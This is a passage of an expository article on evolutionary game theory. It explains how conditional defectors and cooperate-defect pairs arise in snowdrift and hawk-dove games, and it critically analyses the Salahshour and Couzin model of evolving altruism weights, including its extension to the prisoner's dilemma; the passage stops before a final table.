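# Conditional defection in anti-coordination games: how evolution can produce stable cooperate-defect pairs

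## The three classes of game and the cost of coordination failure

In an anti-coordination game, each of two players does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. For example, when two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, each should wait if the other drives on and drive on if the other waits. Versions of the game include hawk-dove, chicken and snowdrift. Biologists use them to study contests over territory or food, and economists use them to study bargaining and the sharing of tasks.

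By convention, the accommodating action is called "cooperate" and the other "defect". A conditional defector defects against a partner who cooperates and cooperates with a partner who defects. In an anti-coordination game, this is the best response to either action. When a pair follows the rule, one player cooperates and the other defects, so they avoid mutual defection. Whether evolution can produce and maintain such players depends first on the payoffs.

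### Four payoffs and two signs

Four numbers describe a symmetric two-action game, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs. The entries below are a player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

A player's best reply is the action that pays most given what the partner does. Defection is the best reply to a cooperator when T − R is positive, and to a defector when P − S is positive. The signs of these two differences are enough to sort the games into classes, as Salahshour and Couzin (2025) do in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*.

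If both differences are positive, defection is the best reply whatever the other player does. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for testifying against the other, so both testify and do worse than if both had stayed silent (R is greater than P).

If T − R is negative and P − S is positive, the best reply is to match the partner, so the game is a coordination game. The usual example is the stag hunt, which Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, trace to Rousseau. Hunters need each other to bring down a stag, and a hunter whose partner leaves to chase a hare gets nothing.

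If T − R is positive and P − S is negative, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, and the game is an anti-coordination game. *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors* (2014) tells the snowdrift story, in which a blizzard traps two drivers on opposite sides of a drift. Each would rather sit in the car while the other digs, but would rather dig alone than spend the night there.

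The remaining combination makes cooperation the best reply to everything, and Salahshour and Couzin set it aside as trivial.

In the snowdrift story, let b be the value of getting home and c the effort of clearing the road. Then T = b, S = b − c and P = 0, and if two diggers split the work evenly, R = b − c/2. The running example from here on uses Salahshour and Couzin's base values, T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, which correspond to b = 5 and c = 4. An even split would make R equal to 3. Salahshour and Couzin let R vary, and two values are useful to follow. R = 2 could describe two diggers who get in each other's way, and R = 4 could describe two who work better together than alone.

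### Equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. John Nash developed the concept in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) for players who act independently and form no coalitions. Let u(p, r) be the average payoff of a player who uses strategy p against a partner who uses r. The pair (p, r) is a Nash equilibrium if u(p, r) ≥ u(p′, r) for every alternative p′, and the same holds for the partner.

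An anti-coordination game has three of these equilibria. In two of them one player cooperates and the other defects, and they differ only in who does which. The third is a mixed equilibrium: both players randomize, each cooperating with a probability q that leaves the other indifferent between the two actions. Indifference means that cooperating and defecting earn the same against such a partner:

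qR + (1 − q)S = qT + (1 − q)P,

which gives

q = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P).

Nash's players reason. Evolutionary game theory replaces the reasoning with reproduction: individuals inherit or copy their strategies, and strategies that pay more leave more descendants or imitators. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the matching notion of stability in 1973. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that does better than any rare alternative once almost everybody uses it. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of the field, break this into two conditions. Strategy p is an ESS if, for every different strategy m,

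- u(p, p) ≥ u(m, p), so that a rare mutant earns no more than the residents do, and
- whenever those two payoffs are equal, u(p, m) > u(m, m), so that residents do better against the mutant than it does against its own kind.

If the last inequality is only "at least as great", the strategy is neutrally stable. Selection then neither favours nor removes the mutant, and its numbers can drift.

Neither plain action passes this test in an anti-coordination game. A rare defector among cooperators earns T, which is more than R, and a rare cooperator among defectors earns S, which is more than P. The mixed strategy passes. Every strategy earns the same against it, so the result depends on the second condition. The resident's advantage against a mutant who cooperates with probability m is (T + S − R − P)(q − m)², which is positive for any m other than q because T + S − R − P is positive in every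 anti-coordination game. In the running example at R = 2, where q is one quarter, a mutant who always defects earns 0 against its own kind, while a resident earns 0.25 against it.

To see how a population arrives there one needs a rule of change. The standard one is the replicator dynamic, under which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's mean payoff. If x is the share of cooperators and partners meet at random, the rule becomes

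dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(S − P) − (T + S − R − P)x].

At R = 2, the bracket is 1 − 4x. If 5% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.05 on average and defectors earn 0.25, so cooperation spreads. If 50% cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors earn 2.5, so cooperation shrinks. The population moves toward 25% cooperators from any starting mixture.

The other classes behave differently under the same rule. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* models the stag hunt with the equation dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3). Everyone ends up cooperating if cooperation starts above 60%, and defecting if it starts below. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, the last factor is −(x + 1), which is always negative, so cooperation dies out from any starting mix.

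Individuals in the snowdrift population don't need to be able to randomize. Szabó and Fáth point out that if biology permits only fixed types, with each individual always cooperating or always defecting, the population reaches the same proportions through a stable mixture of types. A player who meets a random member of this population faces the same odds as if everyone randomized.

### What the mixed equilibrium costs

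In a stable mixture cooperators and defectors earn the same, and putting q back into either side of the indifference equation gives that common payoff:

(TS − PR)/(T + S − R − P).

*Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) gives the equivalent formula for payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, and describes the result as inefficient. The running example shows how large the inefficiency is.

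| | R = 2 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who cooperate | 25% | 50% |
| Meetings in which both defect | 56.25% | 25% |
| Meetings with one of each | 37.5% | 50% |
| Meetings in which both cooperate | 6.25% | 25% |
| Mean payoff at the mixed equilibrium | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Mean payoff if every pair has one of each | 3 | 3 |
| Mean payoff if everyone cooperates | 2 | 4 |

At R = 2, more than half of all meetings are between two defectors, who get nothing. These meetings are the main form of coordination failure, which in an anti-coordination game means that both players choose the same action. If every pair instead consisted of one cooperator and one defector (a heterogeneous pair), the average payoff would rise from 1.25 to 3, the highest possible at this value of R. At R = 4, the same change would raise the average only from 2.5 to 3, which is less than the 4 that universal cooperation would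 bring.

Avoiding clashes therefore does not always produce the highest total payoff. It does when a cooperate-defect pair earns at least as much together as two cooperators, that is, when T + S is at least 2R. Salahshour and Couzin accordingly count the snowdrift game as a social dilemma only when 2R exceeds T + S. In the textbook versions, the two totals are equal. When snowdrift players split the digging evenly, 2R and T + S both equal 2b − c. In the biologists' hawk-dove game, with a resource worth V and a fight costing C, two doves share V between them and a hawk takes all of V from a dove. Results from these versions can thus hide the question of which pair earns more, which matters as soon as R changes.

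The average of 3 is also split unevenly. In a heterogeneous pair the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1, which is less than either would expect from the mixed equilibrium, whether R is 2 or 4. A player who always had the cooperator's role would be better off if everyone went back to randomizing. This is a feature of conflict games, which are anti-coordination games where R is at least S, so that a cooperator prefers a cooperating partner. In a specialization game, S is greater than R, so a cooperator is better off with a defecting partner, and both roles in a heterogeneous pair have higher payoffs than the mixed equilibrium. *The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (Staab, 2020) studies a specialization game in which two players who pick the same action get nothing.

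### One population against two

If heterogeneous pairs pay so much better, it may seem odd that selection does not simply produce them. Whether it can depends on who meets whom. Suppose that there are two separate populations, say buyers and sellers, and that every meeting is between a member of one and a member of the other. Let x be the share of cooperators among buyers and y the share among sellers. Each population now responds to the other's behaviour:

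dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(S − P) − (T + S − R − P)y]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[(S − P) − (T + S − R − P)x].

If R = 2 again, and 26% of buyers and 24% of sellers cooperate at first, the population starts very near the mixed equilibrium. Buyers meet partners who cooperate slightly less than a quarter of the time, so cooperation gives buyers a slightly higher payoff than defection, and more buyers cooperate. Sellers meet partners who cooperate slightly more than a quarter of the time, so defection gives sellers the higher payoff, and fewer sellers cooperate. Each change strengthens the other until all buyers cooperate, all sellers defect, and every meeting is a heterogeneous pair. If the sellers had started with the slightly higher rate of cooperation, they would have ended up as the cooperators.

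In a single population, the same accident corrects itself. If cooperation drifts up to 26%, everybody meets partners who cooperate 26% of the time, defection gives a higher payoff, and the share of cooperation falls back. There is no second group whose behaviour could move the other way. As Szabó and Fáth describe for the hawk-dove game, the mixed point attracts every mixture in one population but becomes a saddle with two. The saddle draws the two populations in while they behave identically and drives them apart once they differ. A single population can only move along the line x = y.

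Arigapudi and colleagues report as a standard result that two populations end at one of the pure outcomes from almost any starting point if the better-paying action always becomes more common. They identify an exception, in which newcomers do not know how the other population behaves overall, so they observe a few of its members and choose the best reply to what they see. Near a pure outcome, most newcomers see only typical behavior, but a newcomer whose tiny sample happens to include one atypical member will draw the wrong conclusion and act atypically too.

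Whether such errors die out or reinforce each other depends on the sample sizes. With T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0 and S = 0.75, suppose 60% of newcomers look at one partner and 40% look at three. In the population that mostly defects, seeing one unexpected defector is enough to make either kind of newcomer cooperate. In the population that mostly cooperates, seeing one unexpected cooperator makes newcomers defect only if they looked at a single partner. Arigapudi and colleagues derive a condition that multiplies the two effects, (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) × 0.6 = 1.08. Because the product exceeds 1, both pure outcomes are unstable, and the populations drift back to a mixture in which clashes are frequent. If all newcomers look at the same number of partners, and that number is at least two, this way of choosing leads back to the pure outcomes from almost every starting point. Having two populations therefore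 makes heterogeneous pairs possible, but the players must also learn well enough to sustain them.

### Why identical players need a symmetry breaker

With two populations, partners can act differently according to which population they belong to. A buyer knows that she is a buyer and that the other party is a seller. Arigapudi and colleagues note that one population does essentially as well if its members can see which role they occupy in a given meeting, for instance who reached a resource first. A strategy then specifies an action for each role, which gives four strategies: cooperate in both, defect in both, or cooperate in one and defect in the other, either way round. If everyone adopts the same one of the last two strategies, every meeting pairs a cooperator with a defector.

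A symmetry breaker is anything that determines which of two otherwise identical players should yield. It may be a label, ownership of the contested resource, a signal or chance. Without one, the players can agree that one of them should defect and the other cooperate, but they have no way to decide who does which.

The symmetry breaker can work without being fully reliable. Staab considers players who each receive a recommended action before they play, and works out how strongly opposed the two recommendations must be for evolution to favour following them. In the running example, a player told to defect should do so if the partner will cooperate with a probability above q, because defection is then the better reply. A player told to cooperate should do so if the partner will defect with a probability above 1 − q. These thresholds are 25% and 75% at R = 2, and both are 50% at R = 4. At R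 = 2 the cooperator, who has the lower payoff, needs the more reliable signal, because mistakenly cooperating with a cooperator forfeits 3 points while mistakenly defecting against a defector forfeits only 1.

Where no such cue exists, players may create one. In Staab's model, everyone begins with the same wealth, and fitness rises with wealth at a diminishing rate, so a fair gamble on its own lowers expected fitness. Evolution still favours gambling because it creates differences in wealth that partners can use to coordinate. The richer partner takes the lead and the poorer defers, and avoiding clashes raises expected fitness by more than the gambles lower it.

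### Conditional defectors and conditional cooperators

Players can respond to a cue about the situation, such as "buyer" or "first to arrive", or to the partner's likely behaviour, if they can see it in advance. A player who responds to the partner's likely behaviour can be a conditional defector, who does the opposite of what the partner does, or a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Conditional defection is the best-reply rule in an anti-coordination game, and conditional cooperation is the best-reply rule in a coordination game. Neither is the best-reply rule in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to both cooperators and defectors. Similarly, *Discrimination in Heterogeneous Games* (2022) finds that when players can see which of several types a partner belongs to, symmetric equilibria in which they treat the types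 differently arise only in anti-coordination games.

A single conditional defector that recognizes its partners' types perfectly would do better than the fixed types in their stable mixture. At R = 2, a quarter of its partners are cooperators, who yield 5 each, and three quarters are defectors, who yield 1 each. Its average payoff is therefore 2, against 1.25 for everyone else. At R = 4, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Conditional defectors will spread if recognizing partners reduces their payoff by less than this difference.

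Once conditional defectors begin to meet each other, the rule "do the opposite of your partner" is not enough to determine what each player does, because two outcomes satisfy it equally well. Two conditional cooperators have a milder version of this problem. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their rule, but in either case the two players do the same thing, so they don't have to settle who takes which role. Conditional defectors average 3 with each other if something assigns the roles for them, and otherwise they go back to randomizing.

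Conditional defectors can also be exploited. A committed defector, meaning a player who visibly always defects, collects 5 from every conditional defector it meets. Even if conditional defectors can settle which of them yields when they meet each other, and so earn 3 on average from those meetings, committed defectors still invade. The two kinds balance only when committed defectors make up two thirds of the population. At that point both players defect in 44% of meetings, and everyone earns about 1.67 on average. Anyone who proposes conditional defection as a stable outcome therefore has to explain both how two conditional defectors decide which of them yields and what keeps committed defectors out.

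## Evolving concern for the partner in the snowdrift game

Conditional defectors can evolve without being built into a population by hand. In a model published in *Physical Review Research* in September 2025, Salahshour and Couzin let evolution shape how much each player cares about the partner's payoff, and each player then works out what to do. Depending on its degree of concern, a player becomes a conditional defector or a cooperator. Which kind prevails in the snowdrift game depends on what two players do when their game has more than one equilibrium. The paper has only a few sentences on this modeling choice.

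Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, because selection acts on behaviour only through preferences. It predates this model. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a 1998 result by Bester and Güth, who found that altruistic preferences are evolutionarily stable in a simple interaction where each player's effort benefits the other. Salahshour and Couzin apply the approach to every class of two-action game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

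### Payoffs as the players see them

Each player has an altruism weight δ between 0 and 1, which it inherits from its parent. The player values an outcome at

(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × partner's payoff.

When both players choose the same action, they get the same payoff, so the weight has no effect and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are still worth R and P. In a heterogeneous pair, cooperating is worth S + δ(T − S) and defecting is worth T − δ(T − S). In the running example (T = 5, S = 1, P = 0), a selfish player (δ = 0) values the defector's role at 5 and the cooperator's at 1. At δ = ½ both roles are worth 3, so the player is indifferent between them. At δ = 1 the defector's role is worth 1 and the cooperator's is worth 5.

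Partners see each other's weights exactly, and each pair plays a Nash equilibrium of the game as they value it, but reproduction depends on the original payoffs. A fully altruistic player who cooperates with a defector may value the outcome at 5, but its number of offspring depends on the payoff of 1 it received.

Salahshour and Couzin simulate 10,000 players who all start at δ = 0. In the well-mixed version, players meet in random pairs each generation, play once and reproduce. Reproduction is proportional to exp(0.5 × payoff), where 0.5 is the selection parameter, so a player who earns 5 leaves about 7.4 times as many offspring as one who earns 1. One newborn in a thousand, or about ten per generation, gets a new δ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rest copy their parent's.

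In a second version, the players live on a square lattice whose opposite edges join up. Each plays its four neighbours, then copies the weight of one of the five players, itself included. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Salahshour and Couzin also solve replicator equations for an infinite population with 400 possible weights.

### Why only two types exist

Consider a player whose partner is going to cooperate. Cooperating is worth R and defecting is worth T − δ(T − S), so the player prefers to cooperate if its weight is above

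δC = (T − R)/(T − S).

If the partner is going to defect, cooperating is worth S + δ(T − S) and defecting is worth P. The player then prefers to cooperate if its weight is above

δD = (P − S)/(T − S).

Both formulas assume that T is greater than S, as it is in the snowdrift game. (The preprint exchanges the two symbols in one passage of its methods and in a caption to the snowdrift results. The definitions above agree with its table of game classes.)

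In the running example, δC is 0.75 at R = 2 and 0.25 at R = 4. It is higher at R = 2 because a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 3 points so that the partner can gain 1, and only a player who cares three times as much about the partner as about itself would do that. At R = 4, the player gives up 1 point so that the partner can gain 3.

With two thresholds there could be four types of player: those who always cooperate, those who always defect, conditional cooperators and conditional defectors. In an anti-coordination game S is greater than P, so δD is negative (−0.25 in the running example). Since no player has a negative weight, every player prefers to answer defection with cooperation. This rules out conditional cooperators and players who always defect, because both answer defection with defection. Players with weights above δC always cooperate, and players with weights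 below it are conditional defectors.

A selfish player is therefore a conditional defector. The simulated population starts with only conditional defectors, and what evolves afterwards depends on how they treat each other.

### When conditional defectors randomize

When a conditional defector meets a cooperator, the only equilibrium is for the conditional defector to defect and the cooperator to cooperate. When two conditional defectors meet, the game has its usual three equilibria, and Salahshour and Couzin have the pair play the mixed one in their main simulations.

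At a mixed equilibrium, each player's odds must leave the other player indifferent. For a player with weight δ, that means its partner cooperates with a probability q that satisfies

qR + (1 − q)[S + δ(T − S)] = q[T − δ(T − S)] + (1 − q)P.

Solving for q gives the partner's probability of cooperation:

q = (S − P + δ(T − S))/(T + S − R − P).

The partner's probability of cooperating, q, depends on the player's own weight, δ. A player who cares more about its partner finds cooperation more attractive. The partner must then cooperate more to keep the player indifferent, because defection does best against a cooperator. In the running example, q is 0.25 + δ at R = 2 and 0.5 + 2δ at R = 4.

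Suppose that everyone is selfish, R is 2, and a mutant appears with a weight of 0.1. Its concern for others leads them to cooperate with it 35% of the time instead of 25%. The mutant still cooperates with them only 25% of the time, because its probability of cooperating depends on their weights rather than its own. It earns 1.65 on average, while everyone else earns 1.25.

The same holds higher on the scale. Extra cooperation from a partner is worth R − S to a player who is cooperating and T − P to one who is defecting, both positive in the snowdrift game. A player with a higher weight therefore earns more from every partner below δC, and the same from partners above δC, who cooperate anyway.

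The advantage ends abruptly at δC. A player above the threshold always cooperates, so every partner below the threshold defects and the player gets S, which is 1. Against partners who are also above the threshold, it gets R, whereas a conditional defector would get T. A player just under δC therefore does better than a player above it against every kind of partner, and better than a player well below it when conditional defectors meet.

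The simulations agree with this calculation. Salahshour and Couzin vary R from 1 to 5, which lowers δC from 1 to 0, and find that weights gather along the δC line and almost everyone cooperates. Populations therefore evolve less altruism when mutual cooperation is more valuable. Salahshour and Couzin call the evolved players marginally unconditional cooperators, but by the formulas, the players who do best are conditional defectors with weights just below the threshold. At R = 2, two players with weights of 0.74 cooperate with each other 99% of the time, but either would always defect against a player with a weight of 0.76.

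Given the payoffs in the previous section, full cooperation is not the best outcome at R = 2, and the population passes through a better one as it evolves toward full cooperation. The table below gives the average payoff at R = 2 if everyone has the same weight and randomizes.

| Weight shared by everyone | Probability of cooperating | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 2 |
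| 0.5 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 0.75 (δC) | 100% | 2 |

Above ½, a higher weight still benefits the player who has it but lowers the average payoff. In a population at 0.5, a mutant with a weight of 0.6 earns 2.45, but its partners earn 2.05 instead of their usual 2.25, even though the mutant values their payoff more than other players do. At R = 4 this conflict doesn't arise, and the average rises all the way from 2.5 to 4.

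Population structure matters little in Salahshour and Couzin's simulations. Players cooperate at about the same rate on a lattice as in a well-mixed population, especially when R is well above 1, and the replicator equations predict that rate closely. By contrast, players with fixed actions can cooperate less in the snowdrift game on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. Population size and the mutation rate matter more than structure. With fewer players or rarer mutations, one type can reach fixation by chance, and the population can then switch between periods of high and low altruism.

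The weak point is the mixed equilibrium. The weight rises towards δC only because a partner responds to a higher weight by cooperating more often, yet that partner has no incentive to do so, since any probability of cooperating gives it the same payoff. The model simply assumes that it cooperates at exactly the required rate.

The rule is also harder to justify when a mutant meets a resident. Randomizing makes sense for two identical players who have no way to take different roles, but a mutant and a resident have different weights, and in this model both can see the difference. If players learned or inherited how to act towards partners with higher or lower weights, the mixed equilibrium would be unstable, as it is between buyers and sellers. Mutants and residents would then be expected to stop randomizing when they meet, but each step in the weight's rise depends on them continuing to randomize.

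### When each pair takes one role each

Salahshour and Couzin report that if players use a pure equilibrium instead, the population in the snowdrift game consists of conditional defectors, who form heterogeneous pairs and so avoid the losses from clashing. They report the same outcome whichever principle selects the pure equilibrium. The detailed results are in Supplementary Note 7, whose figures were not available with the preprint, but the outcome follows from the model's payoffs.

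Suppose that when two conditional defectors meet, each is equally likely to get either role. Each then earns (T + S)/2 on average. Every other type of pairing has only one equilibrium.

| Payoff to | Partner is a conditional defector | Partner is a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional defector | (T + S)/2 = 3 | T = 5 |
| Cooperator | S = 1 | R = 2 or 4 |

The conditional defector earns more in both columns because T is greater than both S and R, so no mixture of the two types can be stable. If z is the share of conditional defectors, their advantage over cooperators is 3 − z at R = 2 and 1 + z at R = 4. Both are positive for every z between 0 and 1, so conditional defectors would replace cooperators even in a population made up almost entirely of cooperators. The exponential in the simulations' reproduction rule doesn't affect this, since it preserves the order of the payoffs.

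Once conditional defectors have taken over, the population earns 3 on average, which is more than universal cooperation would earn at R = 2 but less than it would earn at R = 4. At R = 4, the competition between types is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better as a conditional defector whatever type it meets, but a population of conditional defectors does worse than a population of cooperators. In general, this happens when 2R is greater than T + S, which is Salahshour and Couzin's own condition for calling the snowdrift game a social dilemma. Their mechanism does not solve that dilemma under pure-equilibrium play.

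A population that starts at δ = 0 already consists of conditional defectors. If they settle on a pure equilibrium whenever they meet, every pair has one cooperator and one defector in the first generation, and the average payoff is 3 before selection acts. Selection keeps out cooperators and would bring back conditional defectors if cooperators were common, but it does not produce the coordination that avoids clashes.

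### Who gets the better role

Nothing in the model distinguishes two selfish players, who have the same weight and the same information and meet only once. When Salahshour and Couzin's simulations require a pure equilibrium and several exist, the program picks one at random for the pair. This works like a coin toss that both players can see, and it breaks the symmetry between them. If each player tossed its own coin, they would choose the same action half the time and earn an average of only 2 at R = 2 and 2.5 at R = 4.

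With a shared coin, the exact value of δ does not affect payoffs as long as it is below the threshold δC. Any two conditional defectors earn 3 on average, whatever their weights, and each earns 5 against a cooperator. Selection removes weights above δC but does not favor any weight below it, so mutation and chance spread the population over the range from 0 to 0.75 at R = 2, or from 0 to 0.25 at R = 4. Each of these weights is neutrally stable against the others, but none is an ESS.

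This neutrality disappears if the coin sometimes fails. Suppose it fails in one meeting out of ten, and the two players then randomize separately, using the odds of the mixed equilibrium. In those meetings a higher weight still brings more cooperation, and in the other nine it does not lower the payoff, so weights rise to δC again. In most pairs one player would still cooperate and the other defect, and the average payoff would be 2.9 at R = 2 and 3.1 at R = 4. A population with heterogeneous pairs could therefore have any average level of altruism up to the threshold, depending on how well its symmetry breaker works.

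Players might instead use their weights to decide who does what. One way to do this is with risk dominance, a criterion developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. It favours the equilibrium where players would lose more by switching actions by mistake. For each equilibrium, the losses each player would suffer by changing its action alone are multiplied together, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

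Let player 1 have weight a and player 2 have weight b, both below δC. If player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, player 1 would lose (T − S)(δC − a) by switching, and player 2 would lose (T − S)(b − δD). Swapping the roles swaps a and b. After cancelling the common terms, the first product minus the second is

(T − S)²(δC − δD)(b − a).

Since δC is greater than δD in an anti-coordination game, the sign depends only on b − a. Player 1 defects if it has the lower weight. Under risk dominance, the less altruistic partner therefore gets the role with the higher payoff.

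Selection then reduces altruism. A player with a lower weight than its partner gets 5 and the partner gets 1, so the lowest weight in the population always has the advantage. A population at δ = 0 stays there, because any mutant with a positive weight yields to everyone else. Under mixed play with the same payoffs, δ rose to δC.

But risk dominance doesn't determine who cooperates when the players' weights are equal, and selection drives nearly all weights to 0. Most meetings are then between players whose products tie, and they still need the shared coin to earn 3. Without a coin, the natural assumption is that identical players randomize and different players follow risk dominance. Weights still fall to 0 under that rule, and average payoffs end up the same as in an ordinary selfish population. Visible altruism doesn't reduce clashes here, because evolution removes the differences in weight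 that players could have used to coordinate.

Payoff dominance, the other criterion that Salahshour and Couzin mention, selects an equilibrium that both players prefer. A player with a weight below ½ prefers to be the defector, and one with a weight above ½ prefers to be the cooperator. The criterion therefore decides who defects only if one partner's weight is below ½ and the other's is above it. At R = 4 this never happens between conditional defectors, because their weights are all below 0.25. At R = 2 it can happen, and the less altruistic partner again defects. For most pairs, though, payoff dominance also needs a tie-breaker.

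These calculations from the model's payoffs give four different results for the same population.

| What two conditional defectors do | Where selection takes δ | Mean payoff at R = 2 | Mean payoff at R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize | Up to δC | 2 | 4 |
| Take roles by a shared coin | Anywhere below δC | 3 | 3 |
| Take roles by risk dominance, with a shared coin for ties | Down to 0 | 3 | 3 |
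| Take roles by risk dominance, but randomize if their weights are equal | Down to 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

In an earlier model, location breaks the symmetry between players. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, placed players on a square lattice and gave them all the same fixed altruism weight. One randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders its action. It usually picks the action with the higher weighted payoff against its four neighbours' current actions, but occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are rare, the model's stability conditions match Salahshour and Couzin's thresholds. In the snowdrift game, a weight above δC leads to cooperation everywhere, and a weight below it leads to a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors in which each player's four neighbours all take the opposite action.

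Chance determines which players take which role on this chessboard. It creates some patches in which cooperators occupy the white squares and others in which they occupy the black squares, and the patches grow and compete until one pattern covers the lattice. Players must sometimes mistakenly make choices that lower their weighted payoff, or the boundaries between patches stop moving. They must also keep the same neighbours and respond to what those neighbours are already doing, which strangers who meet once and choose simultaneously cannot do.

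Szabó and Szolnoki find that a weight of exactly ½ always leads to the arrangement with the highest total payoff. This is because the threshold δC is below ½ when 2R is greater than T + S, so players with a weight of ½ cooperate when universal cooperation gives the highest total payoff and form heterogeneous pairs when those do. In the running example they would earn 3 at R = 2 and 4 at R = 4, matching the better result in each column of the table above. Szabó and Szolnoki assume that everyone has this weight, but in Salahshour and Couzin's model selection doesn't favour it under any of the four rules. At R = 4, players with a weight of ½ are unconditional cooperators, whom any conditional defector can exploit. At R = 2, randomizing pushes weights above ½, risk dominance pushes them below it, and a shared coin leaves them to drift.

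### Whether the players come to see a coordination game

Salahshour and Couzin write in their abstract that evolved players solve the strategic problems of all two-person, two-action games "by perceiving their games as pure coordination games". In the body of the paper, they explain this to mean that the game the players subjectively play is always a coordination game. That description fits neither of the outcomes reported for the snowdrift game.

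In a coordination game, defection has to be the best reply to defection. This is never true in the snowdrift game for a weight between 0 and 1, because δD is negative. Under mixed play, the population converges on δC, where a player at R = 2 values mutual cooperation at 2, cooperating with a defector at 4, defecting on a cooperator at 2 and mutual defection at 0. Cooperation is therefore much better than defection against a defector and exactly as good against a cooperator. Such a player has little need to coordinate, since it can cooperate without knowing what its partner will do.

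The claim fits pure-equilibrium play even less well. Every player is below δC, so each still does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's choice. The players perceive an anti-coordination game, just as selfish players do, and they avoid clashes because something outside their preferences assigns the roles.

One could call an anti-coordination game a coordination game in a looser sense, since two players who need to take different roles must coordinate on who takes which. Renaming one player's actions would turn "do the opposite" into "do the same". But the original game between selfish players is already a coordination game in this sense, so evolution has not changed how the players perceive it. "Coordination game" could also mean that the players' interests coincide. In the snowdrift game this happens only at a weight of ½, where both partners assign the same value to each outcome,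 and evolution does not tend to stop there.

A narrower finding does hold up. Selfishness is unstable and cooperation rises if partners can see each other's weights and randomize as the mixed equilibrium requires. Partners must see the weights because they would otherwise have no reason to respond to a higher one.

The range of possible weights also matters, because it keeps committed defectors out. In the running example, a player would answer defection with defection only if its weight were below −0.25, meaning that it would accept a loss to hurt its partner. Salahshour and Couzin allow no negative weights, so mutation can never produce such a player. Other work in the same tradition does allow spite. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* credits Bolle and Possajennikov, writing separately in 2000, with extending Bester and Güth's model to show that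 spiteful preferences can be stable when each player's action harms the other.

A visibly spiteful mutant would be a committed defector and would collect 5 points per meeting in either of the evolved populations. If reproduction were proportional to payoff, spiteful players would spread through a population at δC until they made up three quarters of it at R = 2 or half at R = 4. The average payoff would then be 1.25 or 2.5, the same as before any altruism evolved. In a population of conditional defectors who share a coin, spiteful players would spread to two thirds, like the committed defectors in the previous section.

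## The same model in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player answers defection with defection, which only a spiteful player would do in the snowdrift game. When Salahshour and Couzin start with every altruism weight at 0 here, the initial population therefore consists of committed defectors. The model is the same except for the payoffs, which are now T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, with R again varying from 1 to 5.

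The threshold for cooperating with a defector, δD, is now 0.2 at every value of R. The threshold for cooperating with a cooperator, δC, is (5 − R)/5 and falls as R rises. Both thresholds are positive, so unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators can always exist. Players with weights between the thresholds are conditional defectors when R is below T + S − P = 4, because δC is then higher than δD. When R is above 4, δD is higher and these players are conditional cooperators.

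### Below R = 4, conditional defectors lose to defectors

At R = 3, δC is 0.4, and players with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 are conditional defectors. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and the partner gains only 3. A moderately altruistic player therefore cooperates with defectors but not with cooperators. Conditional defectors in this game care more about their partners than defectors do, although Salahshour and Couzin describe them as "anti-social".

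The table shows average payoffs at R = 3 if two conditional defectors use a shared coin to decide who cooperates.

| Payoff to | Partner is a defector | Partner is a conditional defector | Partner is a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Conditional defector | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cooperator | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a conditional defector earns as much as a defector against cooperators, but less against defectors (0 instead of 1) and against other conditional defectors (an average of 2.5 instead of 5). Randomizing doesn't help, because two conditional defectors with equal weights then average at most 3. Conditional defectors therefore never spread, and the simulated populations stay at mutual defection with a payoff of about 1.

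The prisoner's dilemma differs from the snowdrift game in the order of S and P. Cooperating with a defector earns less than mutual defection (0 against 1), whereas in snowdrift it earns more (1 against 0). A heterogeneous pair lasts only if the cooperating partner would lose by switching to defection, and in the prisoner's dilemma that partner would gain. A better symmetry breaker cannot fix this, because a selfish player whom the coin assigns to cooperate does better by ignoring the coin. This holds even at R = 2, where a heterogeneous pair earns 5 points in total and two cooperators earn only 4.

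### Above R = 4, three types chase each other

At R = 4.1, a player gives up only 0.9 by cooperating with a cooperator, but still gives up 1 by cooperating with a defector. The threshold δC drops to 0.18, just below δD = 0.2, and a player with a weight between the two is a conditional cooperator. This band is so narrow that, with about ten mutants per generation, a new conditional cooperator appears only about once every five generations. At R = 4.5, the band is five times as wide.

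When two conditional cooperators meet, the payoffs as they value them form a coordination game, and in the main simulations they play its mixed equilibrium. If both have a weight of 0.19, each cooperates half the time. The average payoffs at R = 4.1 are then as follows.

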